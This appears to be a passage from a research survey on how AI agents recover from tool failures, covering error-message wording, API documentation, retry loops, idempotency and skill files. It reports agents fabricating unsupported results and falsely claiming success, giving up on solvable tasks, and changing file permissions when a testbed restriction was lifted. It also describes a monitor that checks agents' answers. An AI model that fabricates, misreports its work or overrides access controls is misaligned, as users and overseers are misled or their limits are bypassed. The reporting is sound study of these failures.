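| The same plus valid alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same plus valid alternatives, as labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

The alternatives account for most of the gain. Telling the agent more precisely where the plan failed hardly helped, and formatting the alternatives as labelled data instead of prose did not detectably affect success.

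Allowing more attempts did not make up for the lack of a written remedy. When the limit rose from four attempts to eight on a subset of 15 games, Qwen still won 4 and Llama 2 in the raw-message condition. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks whose tools malfunction but always leave a way to reach the answer. The best of twelve models completed 51.3% of the tasks. Targeted recovery hints fixed many of the failures, while extra rounds of reasoning gave smaller gains.

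Few real systems can list every valid repair the way a game engine can list every valid command. The program checking the work also has to detect the failure. When Ray and Goyal tried 15 programming problems with Qwen, all of its first answers passed the one visible test, including a wrong one, so there was no feedback to give.

### Documentation of normal use

Most API documentation describes normal use rather than errors and their remedies. It lists the endpoints (the addresses a program can call), their arguments and what they return. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested whether this kind of documentation helps.

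Agent-Diff has 224 tasks on replicas of four office services: Box for files, Slack for messages, Linear for project tracking, and Google Calendar. The agent writes code that calls the service, and a run passes only if the service ends in the required state with no unexpected changes. In one condition the prompt gave the service's name and address, and in another it also included the service's specification. Adding the specification raised the average pass rate across nine models by 7.0 percentage points. A score that gives partial credit rose by only 2.4 points, a gain that Pysklo and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

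They then took one run for each model, task and condition (4,032 in all) and had another model label the errors in each run. The prevalence figures below combine both conditions.

| Error cause | Share of runs | With the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning failures | 53.6% | 25.9 points less common; recovery up 20.8 points |
| Parameter errors | 43.3% | Recovery up 21.3 points |
| Hallucination | 36.8% | 21.2 points less common |
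| Incomplete execution | 29.5% | Recovery 0.0% in both conditions |
| Execution errors | 19.6% | Recovery reached 54.8% |
| Wrong endpoint | 10.3% | Down to 0.5% of runs; none passed in either condition |

(Pysklo and colleagues elsewhere put the prevalence of execution errors at 23% to 30%.)

It makes sense that parameter errors became easier to repair, because the specification contains the correct name or format for a rejected argument, even though it has no entry for the mistake. In eight of the nine models, runs scored higher when the agent looked up a correct value. Repeating the same call unchanged went with lower scores, also in eight of the nine models, presumably because few errors on these replicas clear by themselves.

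The 21.3 points still don't isolate how much documentation helps after an error. Recovery here appears to mean that a run containing the error still passed, and a specification can also help with the rest of the task, so runs may pass more often for reasons unrelated to the repair. The specification also prevented many errors, so the remaining ones may have been easier. This is a version of the selection problem, even though the tasks in both conditions were the same.

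The 0% recovery rate for incomplete execution is less informative than it looks, because the label applies to runs where the agent skipped part of the task or stopped too early, and these can hardly pass a test that requires the whole task. The useful finding is that a reference manual does little to help an agent that stops before trying.

Agent-Diff also separates the effect of documentation from that of familiarity better than most studies do. In July 2025, after the training cutoff of most of the tested models, Box released endpoints for organising files into "hubs". Giving agents the specification raised scores by 19.0 points on hub tasks and 3.4 points on other Box tasks. In one hub task without the specification, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried an older feature called collections, got empty replies and claimed success. With the specification, it used the right endpoints and finished the task.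 These are differences in task scores, not in recovery from a given failure, but they suggest that documentation helps most with features the model didn't see in training.

### Advice that makes no difference or does harm

An agent that gets advice after a failure usually also gets another chance to act, and that chance may be what helps. Gupta (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *AgentFaultBench*. Agents had to read files on a private installation of GitLab (a service for managing software projects), create one specified issue, write a report and verify the result. The injected faults included brief rate limits, temporary server errors, a forged verification result and a permission that disappeared partway through.

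When an agent tried to finish with required steps missing, the harness gave it another turn. In the neutral condition, the accompanying message simply invited it to continue or revise its answer. In the advice condition, it listed the unfinished steps and gave instructions on retrying and on when to report failure. The main comparison, with 1,944 planned runs including an older form of advice, gave these results:

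| Model | Effect of advice on success | Range allowing for missing outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −8.33 points | −8.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.00 points | −3.24 to +1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.06 points | −4.63 to +11.11 |

GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral message but failed with advice in 20 pairs of runs, all involving rate limits of one or five seconds. In two other rate-limit pairs, it succeeded only with advice, so across all 72 rate-limit pairs, advice led to 18 fewer successes, a drop of 25 percentage points. In each of the 20 failures with advice, the agent still had working tools but made no further calls and reported that it could not finish.

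The advice ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if any required step was still blocked. This remedy was for a persistent fault, and the agent may have applied it to a transient one. Gupta notes that another part of the message could be responsible, and a small follow-up could not determine the cause.

A revised version that listed which operations had gone through and gave advice on the next step did better. With it, GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 82 of 96 runs, compared with 72 with neutral feedback, and the gain was similar on new but related tasks. The gain can't be credited to the advice alone, because the agent had no other way to get some of the information, such as the number of an issue whose confirmation had been lost. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 already completed every observed recoverable case with neutral feedback, so advice could not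 improve their results on those cases.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, replayed 168 situations from a public benchmark up to a chosen call, made that call fail, and let five OpenAI models continue from the same point, varying only the error message. The remedy was in the error message rather than in separate documentation, but the agent faced the same choice of whether to follow it.

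When the fault was in the agent's own call, such as a missing argument or a wrong unit, the text made almost no difference. Recovery under every message stayed within four points of recovery under a bare "Operation failed." The agent could see its mistake by looking at the call. Faults outside the call gave very different results (recovery averaged over the five models):

| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause only | Cause and a general step | Cause and the tool to call | Cause and an unusable step |
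|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired login | 61% | 82% | 84% | 84% | 45% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 28% | 53% | 0% |
| Rate limit | 59% | 5% | 6% | 88% | 8% |

For the rate limit, the general step was "Wait before retrying." This advice is correct, but the agents had no clock and mostly ended their turn. Naming the call to repeat raised recovery from 6% to 88%. The agents also did far better with no explanation than with the cause alone. This was because they often tried again when given no explanation, and the second call always worked in this experiment. Outside the experiment, an immediate retry might hit the same limit.

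Scoring also matters here. When an agent lacks a permission, Woo and colleagues count stopping as correct, while Xu and Wu count it as a failure because logging in again would have restored access. Neither rule would suit every real service, and an agent can't tell from the word "forbidden" whether logging in again would help.

For expired logins, the unusable step was a terminal command, and the agents had no terminal. They did have a login tool, which they used in most trials when they were given only the cause. Xu and Wu took the command from a real server. In a survey of 150 widely used servers that connect agents to tools, they found 949 error messages with a next step, and about half of these steps depended on something about the caller that the server had no way to detect. Many remedies are written for human developers to read. For credential errors, 62 of 67 steps required a terminal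 command, a settings change or a web page.

### Whether better models need remedies less

Some evidence suggests that more capable models have less need of a written remedy. Without guidance, the larger models Woo and colleagues tested passed 45% of ToolMaze's transient faults, compared with 2.7% for the smaller ones, so the larger models had fewer failures for guidance to fix. In Gupta's later experiments, the strongest models finished the recoverable tasks without advice. The models Xu and Wu tested repaired their own faulty calls regardless of what the error message contained.

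In all these cases, though, the model could get what it needed from the failed call, its training or another attempt. Even a more capable model can't deduce a fact that exists only inside somebody's system. On rate limits, naming the call to repeat raised recovery from 11% to 89% for GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model Xu and Wu tested. In Agent-Diff, the two highest-scoring models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Devstral, gained about 31 points from documentation on the unfamiliar hub tasks and nothing on the other Box tasks. Llama 4 Scout, the lowest-scoring model, gained 13 to 15 points on both. As models improve, documentation may therefore become redundant for common errors but remain useful for local ones.

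Models trained to recover from errors still seem to need written help. *Bench2Robust* (2026) reports that recovery information supplied during a run and recovery behaviour learned in training complemented each other. The evidence for this was strongest for retrying and switching tools. The study used simulated failures and trained each model only once.

Wrong or unusable remedies may do more harm to newer models, however. When the error message for an expired login included the terminal command, GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell by 69 points, to only 6% of trials. The older models lost less: GPT-6 Sol's rate fell by 39 points, GPT-5.6 Sol's by 35 and GPT-5.5's by 18. Astra usually left the repair to the user, although it had the login tool. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models give more weight to written instructions and hand work back sooner, which would fit how the developers describe them.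 The pattern comes from 24 scenarios and one company's models, and Gupta's results offer only limited support. In an earlier experiment, advice lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's success by 7.91 points, about as much as it hurt the much weaker GPT-4o mini.

Deleting the suggested step before Astra read the message brought its recovery rate back to 75%, the same as when the message gave only the cause. That works for expired logins, where the cause already shows what the fix is. For a rate limit or a missing permission, deleting suggested steps would also remove correct ones that the agent needs.

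## What agents do when no remedy is written down

Suppose an agent's order-lookup tool returns "service unavailable" and its documentation has no entry for this error. The agent can repeat the call or change its arguments. It can look for a fallback path, another sequence of actions that reaches the same goal. If its own earlier mistake caused the error, it may have to go back and fix that mistake. It can also report that it can't finish, or give an answer it has no basis for.

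### One message, three situations

The agent's right choice depends on what can still work. *Bench2Robust* builds its episodes around three situations. In the first, the original tool is still viable, so a retry can succeed. In the second, the tool stays blocked for the whole episode, but an equivalent one can do the job. In the third, no route works, and the agent should stop and hand the problem to a person.

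An agent that gets an error like "service unavailable" could retry, switch to another source, or give up. To choose well, it needs to know whether the service will come back and whether another source has the same data. A good documentation entry would include both facts, which are often missing from the error message.

The agent can find out something by retrying. Suppose half of all failures are persistent, and a transient one clears with probability one half on each retry, as in the experiments of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. After $k$ failed retries, the chance that the failure is persistent is

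$$P(\text{persistent} \mid k \text{ failed retries}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{-k}},$$

which is 67% after one retry, 80% after two and 89% after three. On these numbers, the agent should retry once or twice and then change its plan. But the numbers depend on how often this kind of failure persists, and without documentation the agent can only guess. The argument also assumes that retrying does no harm.

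Experimenters who inject failures at random face the same ambiguity. An agent that retries everything looks robust if the fault happens to clear on the next call, while a sensible retry looks like a mistake if the fault persists. *Bench2Robust* avoids this by setting the situation before the episode begins.

### Repeating the call

Repeating an action becomes a problem when the agent can't stop. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, counted an action as repetitive if the agent called the same tool with exactly the same arguments for at least three turns in a row. Such repetition was rarer than giving up, but often seemed to lead to it. One agent said it was giving up because the system didn't respond, and then got stuck repeating that message.

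*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) measured repetition in a model called Jev-1.13.0. The model picked the right tool in all 200 cases when given a request and the documentation of two to four tools. In longer tasks, it repeated steps in 44 of 134 household tasks (failing 30 of those 44), 64 of 100 map-reading tasks (failing 61) and 51 of 100 cooking tasks (failing 44). Some of the repetitive runs succeeded, so a repeated step suggests that a run may fail but doesn't prove it. The counts also include repetition that had nothing to do with a failing tool.

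Agents sometimes keep using a source they would judge useless if asked. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents with a search tool that kept returning unhelpful pages. When asked to judge those pages, Qwen2.5-7B rated them useless 97% of the time and Qwen3-32B 76% of the time, but agents rarely stopped because of such judgments. A lack of information about the failure therefore can't fully explain the repetition.

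The harness can detect exact repetition with little computation. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a loop detector that developers added after seeing agents read a non-existent file over and over. It compares each call's name and arguments with the 20 most recent calls, warns the agent about a repeat, and asks the user to step in if the agent continues. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) detects a loop only after five identical calls in a row. Any change in the arguments resets the count, so it would miss an agent that varies some irrelevant detail each time.

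A reminder is often enough to end a loop. In *RADAgent* (2026), which automates a genetics pipeline, a message telling the model to stop and summarise ended 12 of 14 loops. These were easy cases, though, because in most of them the model had not recognised that its task was complete.

In other cases the loop is in the program around the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and flagged 74 possible endless loops, many of them retries with no upper limit. One project keeps asking the model for a plan until the reply has the right format. If the model never produces that format, the program keeps asking until someone stops it from outside.

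### Changing the call or its surroundings

Changing the arguments helps when the fault is in the agent's own call. Xu and Wu's models mostly repaired such faults whatever the error message contained, and diagnosis scores also suggest that these faults are easier to handle. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) gave models partly executed plans that contained errors and scored their diagnoses. When the error was recent, GPT-4o mini scored 50 to 58 out of 100 on wrong or missing parameters, compared with 34 to 41 on planning mistakes such as a step placed before the one it depends on. DeepSeek-V4-flash scored higher on both, with a smaller gap. An agent can see a wrong parameter in the call itself, but it has to compare several steps to find a planning mistake.

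The agent may keep changing the call until it returns something, and end up answering a different question. For example, if the sales file for March is missing, the agent may open the file for February instead, which will load without an error.

Sometimes the agent can remove the obstacle itself. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, the agent lacked permission to read some files, and the testbed normally stopped it from changing those permissions. With this restriction lifted on 24 tasks, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. Many programming guides include the command that changes a file's permissions, so this failure was probably familiar to DeepSeek even though nobody had documented it for the task. In a real system, somebody may have set the permission on purpose, and the agent couldn't tell that from the error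 message.

### Finding another route

In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can find another way to complete a task when a tool suddenly becomes unavailable. They turned a public collection of database questions into 830 test questions and 4,450 functions, and had a language model write the functions' documentation. Every question has at least two solutions that share no functions. One is a single function that answers the question directly, and another is a chain of functions that gives the same result.

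The agent searches for functions by description and writes code to call them. In the faulty condition, the environment disables the first function the agent uses to attempt a solution, but the task stays solvable. The agent sees a message such as "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function."

| Model | Correct, no fault | Correct, function disabled | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
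| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 44.9% |

The message told the agent to use another function, but not which one. In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, depending on the model, a function the agent needed never appeared in its search results. In another 12% to 26%, it appeared but the agent didn't use it. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 still lost about a third of their accuracy when Wang and colleagues added clarifying hints, so vague questions don't explain the loss.

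These results date from August 2025, and the study left out the newest commercial models at the time because of their cost. Newer models have done no better on similar tests. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026, is one such test, with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. As in *Hell or High Water*, the agent has to search for tools, and at least one route always stays open. The tasks are longer, each requiring at least five different tool calls, while questions in the earlier test take at most three steps.

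When the agent's search turns up a blocked tool, the environment swaps in a substitute. The substitute may return an error or nonsense, such as a refund status of "tuna". It may also be a working tool for a related purpose, such as looking up an order's status when the agent needs a refund's status. GPT-5.4 completed 51.90% of the tasks with nothing blocked, around 30% when one route was left, and 11.36% when only the longest route was left.

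On the ToolMaze benchmark, Zhu and colleagues found similar losses when a tool failed permanently and returned an explicit error. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 77.00% to 27.00%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 71.25% to 30.00%. The benchmark's warning prompt raised these figures to 39.50% and 42.50%. The three benchmarks are too different to show a trend, and all predate the newest models Xu and Wu tested.

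### Undocumented or just harder

A blocked tool also makes a task harder for reasons unrelated to documentation. The agent has to take more steps, and the remaining route may be more complicated. In *PlanBench-XL*, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from around 30% to 11% when the only open route was also the longest. The agent had no written remedy in either case, so missing documentation can't explain this part of the loss.

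Wang and colleagues' results suggest that much of the loss in their test came from the search. In another version, they removed the search tool and listed the necessary functions in the prompt, along with a varying number of irrelevant ones. When the prompt listed only the three necessary functions, disabling one barely lowered Qwen 2.5's accuracy. With 81 irrelevant functions added, its accuracy under faults fell below 40%. An entry that named the backup function would shorten the search much as a short list does, so it would probably prevent much of the loss, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

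*Bench2Robust* comes closer to the comparison we want because it ran the same customer-service tasks with and without written help. The help consisted of a list of equivalent tools, rules for when to retry, verify or hand over to a person, and estimates of how often each tool's errors had cleared in the past.

| | No faults | Faults, no added text | Faults, added text | Share of the loss made up |
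|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64.3% | 20.1% | 36.9% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.3% | 33.3% | 39.3% | 24% |

The last column is the gain from the text divided by the loss from the faults. The system also updated the estimates in the text after each task, using the benchmark's verdict on whether the agent had succeeded, so the estimates improved as the test went on. A deployed agent wouldn't usually have that verdict, so ordinary documentation might help less. Most of the loss remained even with the text, which could mean the tasks had become harder or the text was missing something.

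### Repairing earlier work

When the cause of a problem lies several steps back, retrying the current step won't help. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in six agents that operated a desktop computer through screenshots, the mouse and the keyboard, and in some cases the command line. The agents worked on long tasks that spanned several applications. The researchers identified the root cause of each of 619 failed runs, which they defined as the earliest wrong action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have completed the task. Typical mistakes were choosing records from the wrong year or misreading a quantity and then ordering that amount.

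Each agent then took over its own failed run between 0 and 25 steps after the root cause. It had the task, the history, and up to 100 more steps, but no warning that anything was wrong. Experts had already removed any unrelated earlier mistakes, so each run had one root cause to find.

Agents usually missed the error. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised it in at most 44.0% of cases, when it took over the task five steps after the mistake, and no other agent reached 33% at any takeover point. No agent completed more than 25.5% of the tasks at any takeover point, even with three attempts at each. Agents that did well on ordinary tasks weren't necessarily better at noticing errors. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the shorter tasks from which the researchers had built the workflows, but recognised only 7.8% to 18.5% of its own errors.

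Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent recognised the error, only slightly more than the 12.2% when it didn't. Agents often identified a problem but left the wrong data in place or corrected only some of its consequences. We can't attribute the 3.4-point gap to awareness, though, because the errors agents notice may differ from the ones they miss.

Recovery is difficult partly because errors can take many steps to show. Half took 17 steps or more to become evident, and 60% showed only at the end of the run. The agents could see only the last 20 screenshots. When GPT-5.5 took control 25 steps after the mistake instead of 20, its awareness rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, but its completion rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the consequences become easier to see as they spread, while the cause drops out of view. There were also fewer cases at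 25 steps, so the mix of tasks may have differed.

Duan and colleagues report more favourable results. In their recorded runs, agents recovered unaided from 659 of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks and 66 of 201 in web tasks. They counted an error as recovered once the agent had fixed that problem, and they included runs that went on to succeed. Hu and colleagues required the agent to complete the whole task and started only from failed runs, so their sample consists of errors that agents had already failed to fix once.

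Much of the agents' difficulty may be in getting back to a good state. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that computer-use agents did better when the researchers returned them to an ideal earlier point in the task than when they only reset the environment. The agents could evidently do more of the remaining work than they usually do.

An agent can finish a task despite a poor repair. In Guan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 eventually completed 92.61% of the tasks with a recent error. It scored 81.81 out of 100 for diagnosis but only 41.21 for replanning, which measures whether the new plan makes only necessary changes and finishes without unnecessary rounds. A wasteful repair does little harm when the tools are simulated.

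### When the first attempt may have worked

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, measured how often a retry duplicates an action that had already gone through. They used business workflows such as subscription renewals, wire transfers and database changes. They ran each trial twice with the same random seed, once with a fault and once without, and defined recovery as

$$P(\text{success with the fault} \mid \text{success without it}).$$

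In the main study, the server makes the requested change, but the confirmation never arrives. Two small Llama models succeeded in 83.54% of fault-free runs and recovered in 46.72% of the trials where they had been able to do the task.

With a simple rule that repeated any failed call up to three times, 53.33% of trials ended with a duplicate action. The retries were automatic, so this figure measures the danger of blind retrying and is little evidence of the models' own judgment. On five workflows with no protection against duplicates, all 400 trials produced a duplicate action.

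The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label on a request that lets the server recognise and ignore repeats. In the three workflows whose servers supported such keys, duplicates disappeared and the agent succeeded in every trial it could complete without the fault. For subscription renewals, recovery rose from 40% to 100%. In the other workflows the keys had no effect, and the overall gain of 10.72 points was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A request log kept on the agent's side made almost no difference, because it couldn't show whether the server had made the change.

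What the agent should do depends on when the fault occurred. If the server had not yet changed anything, the agent can safely repeat the call. If the server had made the change and only the confirmation was lost, the agent should check for the change before repeating the call, or use an idempotency key. If the server had made only part of the change, repeating the call, attaching a key and keeping a log all failed on the workflows tested. The agent can't tell which of these happened from a timeout message alone. It could at least learn from API documentation whether the server supports keys and how to look up a previous request.

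The main study used old models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Sah and colleagues found the same gap between competence and recovery in newer commercial models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Stopping to report the problem

To stop at the right time, an agent has to judge that further searching is pointless. Wang and colleagues made some questions impossible to answer by providing only irrelevant functions. Llama 3.3 was fairly willing to give up on these, while Qwen 2.5 usually kept trying until it ran out of turns. On solvable questions, runs that ended in a correct answer took fewer turns than those that ended in a wrong one. This suggests that persistence seldom helps, although the same pattern would appear if harder questions took more turns and were more often answered wrongly.

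An agent can also stop too soon. Every task in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* had another route to the answer, so an agent that reported the data as unavailable had missed a solution, even if the report was honest. Of the runs with a fault, 37.1% ended with such a report or with no result at all. Among runs with a permission error, the share was 78.1%.

Unlike ToolMaze, the benchmarks that *Bench2Robust* builds on give no credit for stopping correctly, so *Bench2Robust* includes impossible episodes in training but leaves them out of its scores. It also avoids rewarding correct stops in training, since a model might learn to give up on tasks it could have finished.

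### Making up a result

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* measured how often agents presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. Its testbed has a real file system, real databases and a local web server, so many of the errors are those an ordinary computer would produce. Four agents attempted 30 tasks under nine kinds of fault, with a fault planned in 2,100 runs. A separate model compared each final answer with the known correct one.

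DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of runs, Llama-3.1-70B in 18.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. Haiku gave correct answers almost as often as DeepSeek (62.9% against 67.6%), so an agent with a high success rate may still fabricate when it fails.

| Fault | Fabricated | Correct | Reported failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 39.5% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 55.6% | 28.1% |
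| Permission denied | 15.3% | 6.6% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 60.0% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 58.3% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 33.3% | 53.4% |
| Script error | 11.1% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| File not found | 11.1% | 58.6% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 55.3% | 38.6% |

"Fabricated" covers two different kinds of error. In one run, the agent received half of the rows in a sales table, added them up correctly and reported revenue of 32,000 when the true figure was 48,750. It did not invent anything, but it failed to notice that rows were missing. An agent that gives a figure from a file it could not open is making the figure up. The high rate of fabrication for partial data probably comes mostly from the first kind of error.

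Another experiment kept the tool and the step fixed and changed only what the faulty call returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after an explicit denial. None of these responses included a written remedy, so the difference comes from how the failure looked to the agent.

The paper argues that the kind of fault matters more than the model. Its data support this, but both effects are small. The kind of fault explains about 6% of the variance in fabrication, and the model about 4%. The paper also reports that agents which retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This comparison is less informative than it appears because partial data never counts as a visible failure, which puts every run with partial data in the low-retry group.

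Asking the agent to be honest helped when it had already detected that something was wrong. An instruction never to state a value it hadn't obtained from a tool cut fabrication after permission errors from 15% to 6%, but after partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. Stopping the agents from writing out their reasoning raised fabrication overall from 17.3% to 25.6% and left correct answers unchanged. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models detected failures less often, although Kraishan compared different models, while this experiment kept the same models and changed the prompt.

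The researchers then added a monitor. After an error appears, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) reviews the agent's steps and can send it instructions. Before the agent submits its answer, a program checks whether the main values appear in any tool output, and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. Finally, the stronger model checks whether the answer addresses the question that was asked. If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once.

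With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Claude Haiku also fabricated less, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 points. Verification may not explain all of the improvement, because the monitor's instructions include a short guide to recovery (retry a timeout once or twice before switching, and don't retry a denied permission), so the agents were indirectly getting written remedies.

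The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of 324 such runs because no error had triggered it. The final checks couldn't catch these answers either, since a total calculated from half the rows agrees with every row the agent received.

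## What skill files help with and where they mislead

A skill file can contain both the remedy for a failure and the steps that usually avoid it. Most studies of skill files compare how often agents complete a task with and without the file, and don't inject faults. They therefore measure the file's effect on the whole task, not how often agents recover from a particular failure. Some also sort the failed runs by cause, which gives an idea of the failures a written procedure prevents.

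### From the file to the action

A skill is usually a folder built around a text file called SKILL.md. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides a skill's content into four kinds. A name and a short description indicate when the skill applies. The main text gives steps, rules and checklists. Extra files may hold scripts, templates or examples. The skill may also explain how to test the result and when to stop.

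Some skills also document errors. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote skills to a template with a section on common failures. Each entry in that section gives a sign to look for and a fix. The template also lists preconditions that must hold before the agent starts.

To benefit from a skill, an agent has to find it, judge that it applies, follow its steps, adapt them where the task differs, and abandon them if they don't work. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) lists several ways a well-written skill can still fail. The agent may never open it, or may open it and run the wrong script. Two skills in the same workspace may conflict. A model update can also change how the agent interprets an unchanged file.

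### How much curated skills help

The first version of *SkillsBench* (February 2026) tested seven combinations of agent and model in 7,308 runs, with no skills, curated skills, or skills the agents had written themselves. The latest version, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), uses more recent models and a slightly different set of tasks.

| | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 86, in 11 domains | 87, in 8 domains |
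| Agent and model combinations | 7 | 18 |
| Average gain from curated skills | 16.2 points | 16.6 points |
| Largest gain in a domain | 51.9 (healthcare) | 28.8 (natural science) |
| Smallest gain in a domain | 4.5 (software engineering) | 9.7 (mathematics and operations research) |
| Tasks with worse results | 16 of 84 | 13 of 87 |
| Self-written skills, compared with none | No average benefit | 8.1 to 11.5 points worse |

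In the latest version, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The domain figures aren't comparable between versions because they group the tasks differently.

Some of the largest gains came from specialist knowledge. In one task, agents had to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, they tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of runs passed. The curated skill specified the distribution that US government hydrologists use and included the function calls, and 68.5% passed. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help least in fields that the models' training already covers well, such as software engineering. This fits Agent-Diff's finding that API documentation helped most with features newer than the models.

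The benchmark favours tasks where skills matter. Reviewers rejected tasks whose results didn't measurably differ with and without skills, and contributors had to confirm that a skill made the task significantly easier. The skills were also better than usual, averaging 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for public skills. The 16.6-point gain reflects good skills used on tasks that need them, and we should expect a smaller gain from an arbitrary skill on an arbitrary task. Li and colleagues also note that they had no control with an equal amount of irrelevant text.

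The evidence of harm is weaker in the latest version. The largest drop on any task was 7.4 points, a difference of four runs out of 54 per condition. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, the largest drop in the first version was 39.3 points, on a task where the models already did well and the skill gave conflicting guidance.

Li and colleagues compared runs on the tasks where agents did worse with skills and found three recurring problems. Some skills prescribed a heavy procedure where a simple one would do, some replaced a better approach the agent would have taken on its own, and others directed the agent to specialised software it couldn't debug. These skills typically described one correct method without explaining when it applied or what to do if it failed.

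More documentation also wasn't always better. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. Tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7 points, but there were only five of them.

### Which failures become rarer

Jiang and colleagues studied what changes inside a run. They collected records of an agent's attempts at command-line tasks that it sometimes completed and sometimes failed. For each task, a model turned five of these records into a skill file, with mixtures ranging from all successes to all failures. Agents then tried the task with no record of earlier attempts, with cleaned-up records of the five attempts, or with the skill file. Because the records and the skill file came from the same attempts, comparing them isolates the effect of turning experience into a procedure.

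Another model compared 528 sets of three runs, one per condition, and gave each run one outcome label. All the runs came from Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Cause of failure | Share of runs, no skill | Share of runs, skill |
|---|---|---|
| Environment or setup | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Output in the wrong format | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| Background service not kept running | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Corrupted shell command or code | 1.1% | 0.2% |
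| Wrong algorithm | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Result never checked by running it | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Out of time | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Guidance misapplied or ignored | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| Limit of capability or safety rules | 1.1% | 0.4% |

The first four causes are operational faults, and together they fell from 16.5% to 4.4% of runs. A missing software package tends to cause the same problem on every attempt, and the same command fixes it, so one good entry can prevent many failures. Wrong algorithms and missing runtime checks together fell only from 20.8% to 19.1%. An agent that has misunderstood the problem can follow every setup step correctly and still compute the wrong thing.

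More surprisingly, agents kept omitting runtime checks even though the template ends with a section on verifying the result. Including a step in the file evidently doesn't ensure that the agent carries it out, or does so in a way that would reveal the error.

Failures from misapplied or ignored guidance rose by 9.2 points, which would cancel much of the gain if the skills had caused them all, but they probably didn't. Each run has only one label, so a run that would have failed because of a wrong algorithm might be labeled as misapplied guidance when a skill is present. The labels are also imprecise, since the judge labeled 10.4% of the no-skill runs as successes guided by a skill, although Jiang and colleagues gave the agents no skills in those runs.

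In these comparisons, 61.9% of runs succeeded with a skill and 59.1% without one, but the uncertainty interval for the difference (−2.3 to +8.0 points) includes zero. Skills had a clearer advantage, 6.1 points, over the cleaned-up records. The records often led agents to run out of time, possibly because they preserved so much of the earlier exploration, including its many dead ends.

The small gain over no skill seems to be partly due to chance in sampling. The comparison used only one run per task in each condition, and it used the same 88 no-skill runs as the baseline for all six mixtures of successes and failures. Codex had made five attempts at each task in each condition. Across all of those attempts, it succeeded 55.0% of the time without a skill and 66.2% with one, which suggests that skills helped it by about 11 percentage points on tasks it had already tried.

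### Procedural anchoring

Jiang and colleagues also had the judge label how each skill affected its run. The judge labeled 65.7% of cases "procedural anchoring", meaning the skill gave the agent a usable procedure, such as an order of steps, a sequence of tools or a plan for checking the result. In just 4.5% of cases, the skill supplied domain knowledge that the agent had lacked.

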